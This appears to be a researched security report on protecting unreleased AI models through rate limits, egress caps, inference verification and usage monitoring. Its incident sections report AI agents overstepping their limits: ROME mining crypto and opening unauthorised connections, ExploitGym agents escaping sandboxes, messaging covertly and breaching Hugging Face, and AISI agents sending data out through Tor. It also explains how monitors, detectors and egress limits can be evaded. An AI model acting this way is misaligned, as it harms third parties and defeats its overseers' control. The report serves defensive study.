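Anthropic disclosed larger campaigns later in the year. In its September report, it counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July by operators it links to Alibaba. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In an earlier letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

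For several of these campaigns, the published figures allow an estimate of how hard each account worked:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Alibaba, from the letter | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
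| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 282 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | 860 |

A limit of one request a minute per account allows 1,440 requests a day. Every campaign in the table, including Alibaba's on its busiest day, could have stayed within that limit by spreading its requests evenly. Because even this limit would be too strict for ordinary customers, tightening per-account limits was not a realistic way to stop these campaigns.

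Banning accounts reduces *k*, but perhaps only briefly. After Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts before banning them, so that it can remove them together.

A provider can also demand proof of identity, which raises the price of each account. Uren doubts that such barriers will work. Intermediaries in the grey market produce fake identity documents, and if those fail, some travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for in-person checks. The market also has many customers who have nothing to do with distillation, including students and software developers, so it would survive if the AI companies stopped buying.

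### Detecting an attack across accounts

OWASP recommends that operators log every breach of a rate limit and investigate where necessary. An attacker who knows the limit will stay below it, so operators also have to look for patterns within permitted use. To detect attacks on safeguards, OWASP suggests looking for long series of inputs that differ only slightly. Inputs that cover the range of possible questions unusually evenly, or look unusually random, may indicate an attempt to copy the model.

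*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a problem of monitoring traffic, because the signal in one query may be weak but build up over many. A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose a detector scores each query for suspiciousness, and an attacker's queries score on average δ standard deviations above normal ones. If the scores are independent, the total for *n* queries lies

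*z* = δ√*n*

standard deviations above the normal total. With δ = 0.05, a single query reveals almost nothing. An attacker who sends 10,000 from one account reaches *z* = 5, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Spread over 20 accounts, the attack leaves only 500 queries in each, and *z* falls to 1.1, well within normal variation. Extra accounts therefore help the attacker twice, because they shorten the attack and also hide it. If the operator can link the 20 accounts and add up their scores, *z* returns to 5.

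Mixing in normal requests also weakens the signal. If the attacker sends 10,000 harmless requests along with the 10,000 hostile ones, *z* over the whole stream drops from 5 to about 3.5. The proxy networks do something similar. According to Anthropic, Moonshot went further by forwarding to Claude real questions from customers who believed they were using Moonshot's model, and keeping at least some of the answers for training. The wording of such questions can't look artificial, because they come from real users, so an operator has to rely on payments, network addresses and timing instead.

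The three US agencies list other signals, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and individual customers with the throughput of a large company. They also want AI developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records, since attackers deliberately spread their work across these companies.

### Giving away less in each answer

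An operator can also raise *N* by making each answer less useful to an attacker. The classic method is to withhold or round probabilities, which OWASP recommends because many attacks depend on detailed outputs. This works best against parameter recovery and membership inference, but does little against distillation, since an attacker can train a copy on text alone.

The model's reasoning is the most valuable extra output for distillation. Alibaba's operators added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then used the transcripts as training data. Anthropic's countermeasures include giving customers a summary of the reasoning, or a reference code that its own system can use to look up the full text later. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the code, opening a new session, and getting Claude to turn it back into the full text.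 Anthropic has since stopped new accounts on its programming interface from editing the instructions and messages that come before the reasoning, on at least one recent model.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. These may be the same measurement, because a tenfold reduction is 90% and a hundredfold reduction is 99%. If the remaining data is as useful as before, an attacker needs 10 to 100 times as many queries to collect the same amount of data. No plausible change to a rate limit would slow an attacker that much. However, Anthropic can only count the harvesting it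 recognises, and attackers have already adapted to earlier defences.

The US agencies also advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Attackers can try to undo such changes. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of six extraction attacks and ten defences. It includes two attacks that rewrite the protected answers before training on them, either by paraphrasing them or by translating them into another language and back. They built the benchmark because earlier studies differed in their query budgets and in the access they gave attackers, which made the results hard to compare, and the same problem affects any single figure for *N*.

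Deliberately altering answers as a defence would be risky on a model under development. An evaluation team that triggered the defence by mistake would get answers that don't reflect the model's real behaviour, and might not find out.

### How the estimate changes before release

Extra accounts should be much harder to get within an AI developer, because the developer checks people's identities before issuing accounts, and an employee who asks for 20 will have to explain why. A thief has to take over existing accounts or work with their owners.

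Data contractors are the most likely exception. They may work for another firm, and the developer may never have met them. If 300 graders are each allowed to send 500 prompts a day, a dishonest manager with access to all their accounts could collect 150,000 answers daily, about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. A rival could also pay some of the graders, much as the grey market recruits people to pass identity checks. Capping the contracting firm's total queries close to the volume of work the developer has ordered would limit both schemes.

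The other two quantities in the formula tend to favour an insider. Researchers and evaluators usually need higher limits than customers, and some can see token probabilities, full reasoning or the model's internal computations. OWASP's estimates show how these advantages can outweigh having fewer accounts. An outsider who needs 10,000 queries and has 20 accounts, each limited to one query a minute, takes 8.3 hours. An insider with full knowledge of the model might need 1,000 queries, which take 1.7 hours with one account at 10 queries a minute.

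Access to rich outputs should therefore require a separate permission and have its own limit. Most contractors who grade answers don't need probabilities, and evaluators who need them for one test may not need them for the next.

Detection is harder in one respect, because test suites and red teamers can produce the same patterns as a distillation campaign. But the developer can ask an account's owner what the work is for and check the answer against the project plan, which Anthropic could not do with an anonymous proxy.

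Limits should also cover all versions of a model together. OWASP warns that the effective limit can be higher than the configured one if a model has several copies. Training may produce dozens of checkpoints that behave almost alike. If each has its own limit of 1,000 queries a day, a user with access to 20 of them can send 20,000.

### Attacks that limits do not slow

Rate limits have almost no effect on attacks that need only a few queries. OWASP gives prompt injection and indirect leaks of information as examples. A hostile instruction in a web page may work the first time an agent reads it, and one question may reveal something confidential about an unreleased model, such as whether it can perform a particular task.

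An attacker can also use a transfer attack, which means developing an input on a similar model and then using it on the target, so OWASP puts the number of queries needed on the target at zero. A model similar to the one under development is often already in public use, such as the developer's previous release. If a method of defeating the safeguards works on both, the attacker can spend months refining it on the public model and then need only one request to the new one. The developer's best protection is to test the unreleased model against methods that worked on earlier models.

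An attacker can also get around a rate limit by training a copy of the model on the target's answers. The attacker can then run the copy without any limit to prepare further attacks, so the original limit delays only the copying.

Attackers may not need to send the queries for distillation themselves. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Intermediaries that handled those conversations had recorded and sold them. Each customer may have stayed within every limit, and SenseTime didn't need an account. A contractor that keeps its graders' transcripts from a model under development could also sell them, so the developer also has to control where the model's answers go.

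## Limiting how much data leaves the environment

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model on any suitable machine without the developer's limits, logs or safeguards. They don't need to imitate it by collecting its answers. But they have to move a very large file, and the developer can control how fast data leaves the environment.

### How long a theft would take

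A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 1,000 GB. An egress limit caps how much data can leave the environment that stores the model. Equipment at the environment's boundary, usually on the network connection to the outside, counts the outgoing bytes. Incoming prompts, code and training data don't count toward the limit. If outgoing traffic exceeds the limit, the equipment can delay the excess, or block it and alert the security team.

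time = size of the weights ÷ (number of accounts × data per account per day)

With a limit of 1 GB a day per account, a thief with one account needs 1,000 days to send out the terabyte, and a thief with 50 accounts needs 20 days. If the same limit covers the whole boundary, the theft takes 1,000 days however many accounts the thief controls. The limit also has to apply to the combined size of separate transfers. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists a group called LuminousMoth that split its files to get around a 5 MB limit.

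Ordinary text takes up far less data. At about four bytes per token, a user who receives 10 million tokens in a day uses about 40 MB, or 4% of a 1 GB allowance. The terabyte of weights is as large as about 250 billion tokens of text.

An egress limit also works regardless of how the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB.

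### RAND's recommendations from 2024

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Limits on output from systems that hold the weights begin at SL3, the level meant for criminal syndicates and insiders. At SL3, even authorised users should not be able to read the weights directly from an ordinary computer. RAND offers three alternatives:

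- a narrow interface that performs only approved operations, such as taking in text and returning tokens
- a secure server where researchers can run any code they like, with a cap on total output
- an isolated room where they can work freely with the weights, but which has no outside connection and which no storage device may enter or leave

The narrow interface needs careful design. Even if a function returns only one weight at a time, a program can call it repeatedly until it has them all.

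RAND's example limits look like this for a one-terabyte model:

| Level | What the limit covers | RAND's example | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Servers where researchers run their own code | Under 1% of the weights' size a year | Under 10 GB |
| SL4 | All network connections together, enforced in hardware | 5% a year | 50 GB |
| SL5 | Everything that leaves an isolated network, including disks and documents | 50 GB a month | 600 GB |

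SL5 appears to have the loosest limit, but at that level several people must review and approve anything that leaves the environment, and RAND expects this to happen rarely.

The SL3 figures are harder to reconcile. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, for perhaps 50 accounts at most. Those accounts together could send out 600 GB a year, 60 times what the 1% cap allows. A thief who controlled all 50 would need 20 months to take a terabyte. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, which would shorten the theft to two months.

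Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed considered output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

### What developers have adopted

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" alongside its Claude Opus 4 model, as part of a package called ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. The announcement does not state the limit, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

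The full report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the control as "more unique, experimental", whereas many of the others follow established practice. An early benefit was that Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems before it could restrict it. The company also requires a second person to approve each employee's access to model weights, and it may eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

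ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. These attackers matter a great deal before release, because many researchers who work on a model under development would meet that definition. The egress limit may still slow them down, but Anthropic does not claim that the ASL-3 protections as a whole would stop them.

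Decision-makers from AI laboratories are also among more than 50 participants in a project to write a stricter standard, Security Level 5 (SL5), according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The control for outgoing data in the SL5 guidance, *Prevent Exfiltration*, calls for a physical cap on bandwidth, so that the limit holds even if attackers take over the software undetected. The control is designed for models that are much larger than the output that has to leave, and requires other protections for models that aren't.

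### Making legitimate output smaller

Whether that assumption holds depends on how much text a model produces. Redwood Research's 2024 *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early case for the idea, suggests that a company's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters. If the company expected to generate far more, it would probably have spent more on training a better model. Ryan Greenblatt, the author, called the ratio of tokens to parameters the main uncertainty in the proposal.

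A trillion tokens of plain text take up about 4 TB, four times as much as the weights in the example. Greenblatt therefore proposed compressing the text with a weaker model that the developer can afford to lose. Copies of the weaker model run on both sides of the boundary and predict each token, so the protected side has to send only what the prediction leaves open. If the weaker model gives the correct token a probability *p*, sending it takes about

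log₂(1/*p*) bits

A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit to encode, and one with a probability of 93% takes about 0.1. At an average of 0.1 bits, which Greenblatt considered optimistic, the trillion tokens shrink to 12.5 GB. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave upload limits about a 25% chance of cheaply ruling out theft over the network and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

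*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* takes the idea further by proposing that the most capable model send only short, bit-limited answers to a less capable model, which would write the full text for the user. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, so compression helps the defender more than someone trying to steal the weights.

Much of the output from a model under development doesn't need to leave the environment. If an evaluation team asks 50,000 questions and each answer has 2,000 tokens, the answers take up 400 MB. If a program inside the boundary grades them, only the scores have to leave. *Prevent Exfiltration* recommends this kind of processing and suggests removing the model's reasoning from answers before they cross the boundary.

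### Work that needs the weights

Some research outputs are far larger than text. Suppose a researcher wants to save a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, each token yields 2 MB, and 500 tokens use up a monthly quota of 1 GB. Teams that compare checkpoints may need several complete sets of weights. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and studying models' internals gives full access to the weights, and so fits none of its three alternatives.

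The usual solution is to move the work to the data. Redwood Research proposes an intermediate data centre next to the one that holds the weights, where approved researchers would work with large amounts of data. A second limit would apply to whatever left the site. This probably suits a team that can work in one place better than it suits outside testers or staff in another country.

The limit also slows legitimate transfers between data centres. At 50 GB a day, a developer would need 20 days to send a one-terabyte model to a second site, so someone has to lift the limit or carry encrypted drives there. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy and that the number of copies be fixed in advance. If checkpoints are frequent, approvals could become so routine that nobody reads the requests closely. An attacker who can disguise a theft as an approved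 transfer can also get around the limit. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls as unfinished work.

Network limits don't stop someone from carrying a hard drive out of the building. Redwood Research suggests a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves. RAND recommends banning phones and other personal devices near the weights from SL4 upwards. Small secrets are even harder to contain. RAND notes that an engineer can memorise a model's architecture, the design that the weights fill in, and leave with it.

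### Compression and smaller copies

A thief can also compress the weights before sending them. Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps.

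They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then repaired it using about 0.01% as much text as its original training. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. In the one-terabyte example, 1.15 bits per parameter would reduce the file to 144 GB, which 50 accounts at 1 GB a day could send in three days instead of 20.

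The result for a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, was less alarming. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed to 1.52 bits per parameter, although Brown and colleagues used only a twentieth as much text to repair it. They suggest that still larger models may compress up to 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, and did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

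Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take if the thief had to hide the weights in a public service's normal answers:

time = compressed size ÷ (output per user per day × number of accounts × share of output that can carry hidden data)

They assumed a 3.6 TB model, up to 200,000 accounts under the thief's control and a hidden share of at most 10%. At those maximum values, the formula gives:

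| Each user receives per day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| 10 pages of text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |

If the chance of detection is 0.1% a day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing the text-only transfer from 0.2% to 83%.

A model under development is unlikely to have 200,000 compromised users. If 50 accounts each received 40 MB of text a day, with the same 10% share of hidden data, together they could receive 200 MB of it a day. Sending the 144 GB file would then take about two years, and the model might be obsolete by then. Before release, poorly controlled file transfers are therefore probably a greater danger than hidden data in text.

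Brown and colleagues tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this raised the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%. A hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made worked better, although it can only help trace a theft, not prevent it. The mark survived further training, but the researchers did not test it against deliberate removal.

RAND warns that output limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. Copying a 10 GB model out of the environment would take less than five hours in the 50-account example.

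### Checking answers for hidden data

A developer can reduce the share of hidden data in outgoing answers by checking whether the model produced them. A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens. If a separate, trusted computer has the same prompt and random numbers, it can repeat the calculation and should choose the same tokens. A compromised server has to change some of those tokens to hide data in an answer.

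Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used this method to limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information sent. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 GB of outgoing traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. If an egress limit also reduced the traffic to 50 GB a day, the theft would take more than 4,000 days. The method covers only text from the model, so logs and other files still need their own controls.

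The difficulty is that honest servers also produce mismatches, because tiny rounding differences can change which token comes out on top. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model. An alarm at every mismatch would be useless. Warr, who works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the 2025 paper, and the other two researchers instead add up evidence over many answers:

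1. They measure how often honest answers contain mismatches of different sizes.
2. They start a score at 1, raise it when suspicious mismatches occur more often than that, and lower it when they don't.
3. They raise the alarm when the score reaches 200.

This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, if the prompts and the system stay similar to those in the first step. That condition is hard to meet during development, when checkpoints and software change often and red teamers send unusual prompts. Recalibration should need fairly little data, though, since the experiments used only 250 honest answers per model.

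In tests on four models, the method caught every simulated attacker who did not know the random numbers, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew them could stay hidden by leaking less data. On one model, the method missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token over 250 answers. At that rate, 50 accounts that each receive 10 million tokens a day would leak about 2 MB a day. Leaking a terabyte would take them more than 1,400 years, but leaking a 128-bit encryption key would take only about 4,200 tokens.

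## Detecting runaway, hijacked and unauthorised use

An agent that strays from its task, a thief with a stolen API key and a contractor who shares an account with friends can all stay below a usage limit, so the developer needs another way to detect them. Booth and colleagues cover this in a separate task, PO.5.3, which NIST wrote for AI development and which is not in version 1.1 of the parent framework. It says developers should continuously monitor how software behaves in their development environments and look for suspicious activity. It recommends extending security monitoring to every component that hosts a model or related resources, including interfaces, weights, settings and training data. It also recommends that monitoring tools raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold or otherwise deserves investigation. NIST gives the task High priority but again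 leaves the developer to set the threshold.

### Baselines and thresholds

Monitoring software often starts from a baseline, an estimate of what is normal for a user or a type of job, and raises an alert when use departs from it by more than a set amount. Suppose a researcher used an average of 2 million tokens per working day over the past month, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.5 million. A common rule is to raise an alert if

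today's use > average + 3 × standard deviation

which is 3.5 million tokens here. If daily use followed a bell curve, a normal day would exceed this threshold about once in 740 days. That sounds rare, but a developer with 2,000 users would still get two or three false alarms a day.

Use of a model under development rarely follows a bell curve. If an evaluator sends nothing for nine days and 50,000 requests on the tenth, the daily average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 15,000, so a threshold set three standard deviations above the average is 50,000. A legitimate burst of 51,000 requests before the next release would set off an alert, while a thief could send 49,000 on a quiet day without setting one off.

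A baseline for the type of job suits this work better than one for the account, because the team knows the size of an evaluation in advance. Running 5,000 questions five times on each of two checkpoints takes 50,000 requests. If a job registered as that evaluation sends 80,000, someone should ask why, even if the account has sent more on other days. An intruder can still label a job "evaluation", but to avoid attention, its usage must also match that of an evaluation.

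Developers also have to update baselines as projects change, and a patient attacker can exploit the updates. If a user's consumption grows by 2% a day, it is never more than about 34% above the average of the previous 30 days. The threshold in the first example was 75% above average, so this growth would not reach it. After 90 days, the user consumes almost six times as much as at the start. A fixed quota would eventually stop this. A running score that adds up small departures can catch it sooner:

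new score = max(0, old score + *z* − 0.5)

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the day's use exceeds the baseline. Someone whose use is always one standard deviation above the baseline never triggers the first rule but adds 0.5 to this score every day, so an alert set at 5 triggers after ten days. This method is called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. A researcher who just has more work this month will also trigger the alert.

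### From an alert to a response

Most unusual use has an innocent explanation, so the next step is to compare the alert with other records. The usage log alone often can't settle the matter, because the account in it is valid in every one of these situations:

| Situation | Usage log | Where a difference is more likely to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway agent | A permitted job under the right account | Network traffic, tool calls |
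| Hijacked account | The owner's name, perhaps at the usual volume | Login location, device, newly created keys |
| Employee misusing access | The employee's name and usual device | Project plan, files opened, content of the job |
| Shared account | One name for several people | Simultaneous sessions, network addresses |

The response to unusual use can start small. If a researcher's token use doubles, a message asking what the job is for is usually enough. If someone may have stolen the account, the question should go by phone or through a manager, since the thief may be reading the owner's messages. While waiting for an answer, the developer can cut the account back to its normal rate, which slows legitimate work without stopping it.

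Pausing a job is more expensive, because a training run on 1,024 chips wastes 1,024 GPU-hours for every hour it is stopped. The staff on call therefore need to know beforehand who may order a pause and on what evidence. Suspending an account also has to stop everything the account started. If the developer blocks only the login, API keys may keep working and agents may keep running. Responders should copy the logs and disks before they clean up, or they may destroy evidence.

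### The ROME case

*Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba-affiliated team's report on its model ROME, describes a case in which the runaway user was the model in training. The team was building ROME to program and do other work with software tools. During reinforcement learning, ROME ran code in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep its actions away from other systems.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to probe or reach the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first assumed this was an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured control on outgoing traffic or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

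The team then matched the firewall's timestamps with system measurements and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes, or attempts at a task, in which the model used tools and ran code. The logs of those episodes showed that the model had started the actions itself, though they were neither requested in the prompts nor needed for the tasks. In the most serious instance, the model opened an unauthorised connection to an outside server. It also diverted chips from training to mine cryptocurrency.

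Matching timestamps can be strong evidence. Suppose the episodes in one sandbox fill 20% of the day and ten alerts all fall within them. The probability of a coincidence is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But the team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, so an investigator also has to know which server or sandbox the traffic came from.

The first signal came from network security, not from training metrics. Usage records would have been little help, because the job was running under the right account and on its own chips. Even a record of how busy the chips were might not have helped much, because swings in chip activity are routine. The team describes how a few very long attempts keep running after most of a batch has finished, which leaves many chips underused. Its software also moves chips back and forth between generating attempts and training on them.

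Mining should leave other traces on the chips and servers. A large training job regularly exchanges data between servers and saves checkpoints, while a mining program has little need to do either. A detector could plausibly use this difference, but the ROME account contains no chip measurements to test it on. The account also gives no figures for the number of chips, the duration or the cost, so it shows that such diversion can happen but can't be used to estimate how much it typically wastes.

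After the discovery, the team reviewed the logs of its whole dataset and sorted the unsafe behaviour into categories. It then built a red-teaming system that hid security traps in ordinary tasks, for example by nudging the model to change protected system files as a shortcut. The team also produced examples of safe solutions for further training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that the researchers also tightened the restrictions on the model. Neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios's questions, so the evidence for the case is the team's own account.

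### Alerts that did not stop the work

The ROME team needed time to find the cause of its alerts. In the summer of 2026, responders at OpenAI traced an early alert to the right evaluation and let it continue.

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes and could fetch software packages from an internal store. They broke out through that store, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records several earlier signals:

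| Date | Signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the package store to exchange messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on exchanging messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network | On-call staff linked it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package store under heavy agent activity | Staff found the intrusion, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
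| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and, on 20 July, found the link to Hugging Face |

The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the Hugging Face intrusion began. The responders had correctly identified who was responsible, but an authorised evaluation can still do unauthorised things. This evaluation tested hacking skills, so a network scan would look like a normal part of it. The responders' decision would have been easier if the evaluation's owners had listed the systems it was allowed to touch.

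Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough. After the July outage, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents found another way onto the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The alert of 5 July was the closest thing to resource monitoring, and it came only after the load had made the store unavailable. Counting each agent's requests to the store might have revealed the problem earlier. But many workloads shared one credential, so counting by credential would have combined their traffic. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads after the outage. Information also did not reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, yet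 the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the messages' significance in July.

The shutdown also shows how easily light use can go unnoticed. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all workloads involving the research model's family were shut down. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint, which had received little traffic. Such a checkpoint would never trigger an alert for heavy use, so a developer also needs an inventory of every running version.

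Monitoring systems can themselves become targets. Axios reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. The systems that a tool monitors should not have access to its credentials. Late detection during training can also teach a model to repeat unintended methods. OpenAI found that some models had received positive rewards after using such methods.

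AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had a similar incident in the same month and responded much faster once alerted. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. AISI declared an incident, ended the tests and quarantined systems, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It contained the incident within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*.

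But the activity had begun on 25 July, according to a passage from AISI's technical paper quoted in Willison (2026). Responders could hardly have acted much faster in the last hour, but an earlier alert might have stopped the activity three days sooner. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so outgoing traffic alone was not suspicious, and it drew attention only because it took an unusual route. The later review found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 evaluation runs. AISI knows of no real-world harm from them.

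Anthropic discovered its own incidents by reviewing old transcripts of its cyber evaluations. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). One of the models had scanned roughly 9,000 targets. The evaluations ran in an outside partner's environment that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic partly blames a failure of operational security (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A developer's firewall may not detect activity on a partner's servers, so the two organisations have to agree on who monitors that network and who receives the alerts.

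### Valid accounts in the wrong hands

In all these incidents, the developer or tester had started the job that went wrong, whereas an outsider who hijacks an account runs their own jobs on it. A thief who wants free computing power will probably use as many chips as the quota allows, which stands out against almost any baseline. The loss then depends on how quickly the account is suspended. At $3 per GPU-hour, the earlier example of a weekend theft on 64 chips would cost $11,520, but less than $200 if an alert led to suspension within an hour.

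Someone who wants to use a model rather than the chips can be much harder to notice. In April 2026, journalists reported such a case at Anthropic. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. Launch partners and about 40 other organisations received access for defensive security work.

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous person familiar with the matter. The group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

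Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* includes a longer extract of Bloomberg's report. In this account, the source had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for another company. The group guessed the new model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier ones. To avoid attracting Anthropic's attention, it avoided cybersecurity prompts and tried tasks such as building simple websites. The source also said the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

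Anthropic confirmed far less than Bloomberg's source described, so the details of who did what still depend on that source. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, a spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The news site VKTR later noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities.

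In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Jake Williams, a member of the research firm's faculty, treated it as fact that Anthropic was not detecting the unauthorised access. He thought this suggested that the company was holding the model back more for lack of capacity than for security. Anthropic's statement does not establish what its monitoring had detected, and even good monitoring of volume could miss this kind of use.

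An invented example shows why. Suppose a contractor's account normally uses 2 million tokens a day, with a standard deviation of 0.5 million. Five friends start sharing it, and each sends 20 requests a day of 3,000 tokens each. That adds 300,000 tokens a day, or 0.6 standard deviations, so the three-standard-deviation rule would not flag it. The running score would rise by only 0.1 a day and take 50 days to reach 5, whereas Bloomberg published its report two weeks after the announcement. The example is not evidence of what limits Anthropic had in place.

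Other signals don't depend on volume. An account's first request to a model outside its assignment is suspicious even if it is ten tokens long, and the model service can refuse it if the developer keeps a list of which accounts may use which models. Sessions from several places at once suggest that people are sharing an account. So does a change in the type of work, such as when an evaluation contractor's account starts building websites, although evaluators may have good reasons to do that.

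First-use alerts are least helpful on the day a restricted model becomes available, because every approved user is new. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, security chief of Contrast Security, estimates that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Without a list of approved users' names, a developer could not pick out a few unauthorised users among them.

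### Why most alerts are false

Misuse is rare, which makes even an accurate detector wrong most of the time. Suppose 2,000 people and agents use a developer's unreleased models every day, and one user-day in 100,000 is malicious. (A user-day is one user's activity on one day.) The monitoring detects 90% of malicious user-days and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Over 500 days, this gives:

| Type | User-days | Alerts |
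|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9 |
| Innocent | 999,990 | About 10,000 |

There are about 1,100 false alarms for each true one. The general rule for rare misuse is

false alarms per true alarm ≈ false-alarm rate ÷ (detection rate × malicious share)

or 0.01 ÷ (0.9 × 0.00001) in this example. The staff would get 20 alerts a day and see a real case about once every eight weeks. At 15 minutes per alert, the checks take five hours a day. It would be no surprise if people began to close alerts without much thought. Suspending accounts automatically would be worse, because it would lock out about 20 innocent users every day.

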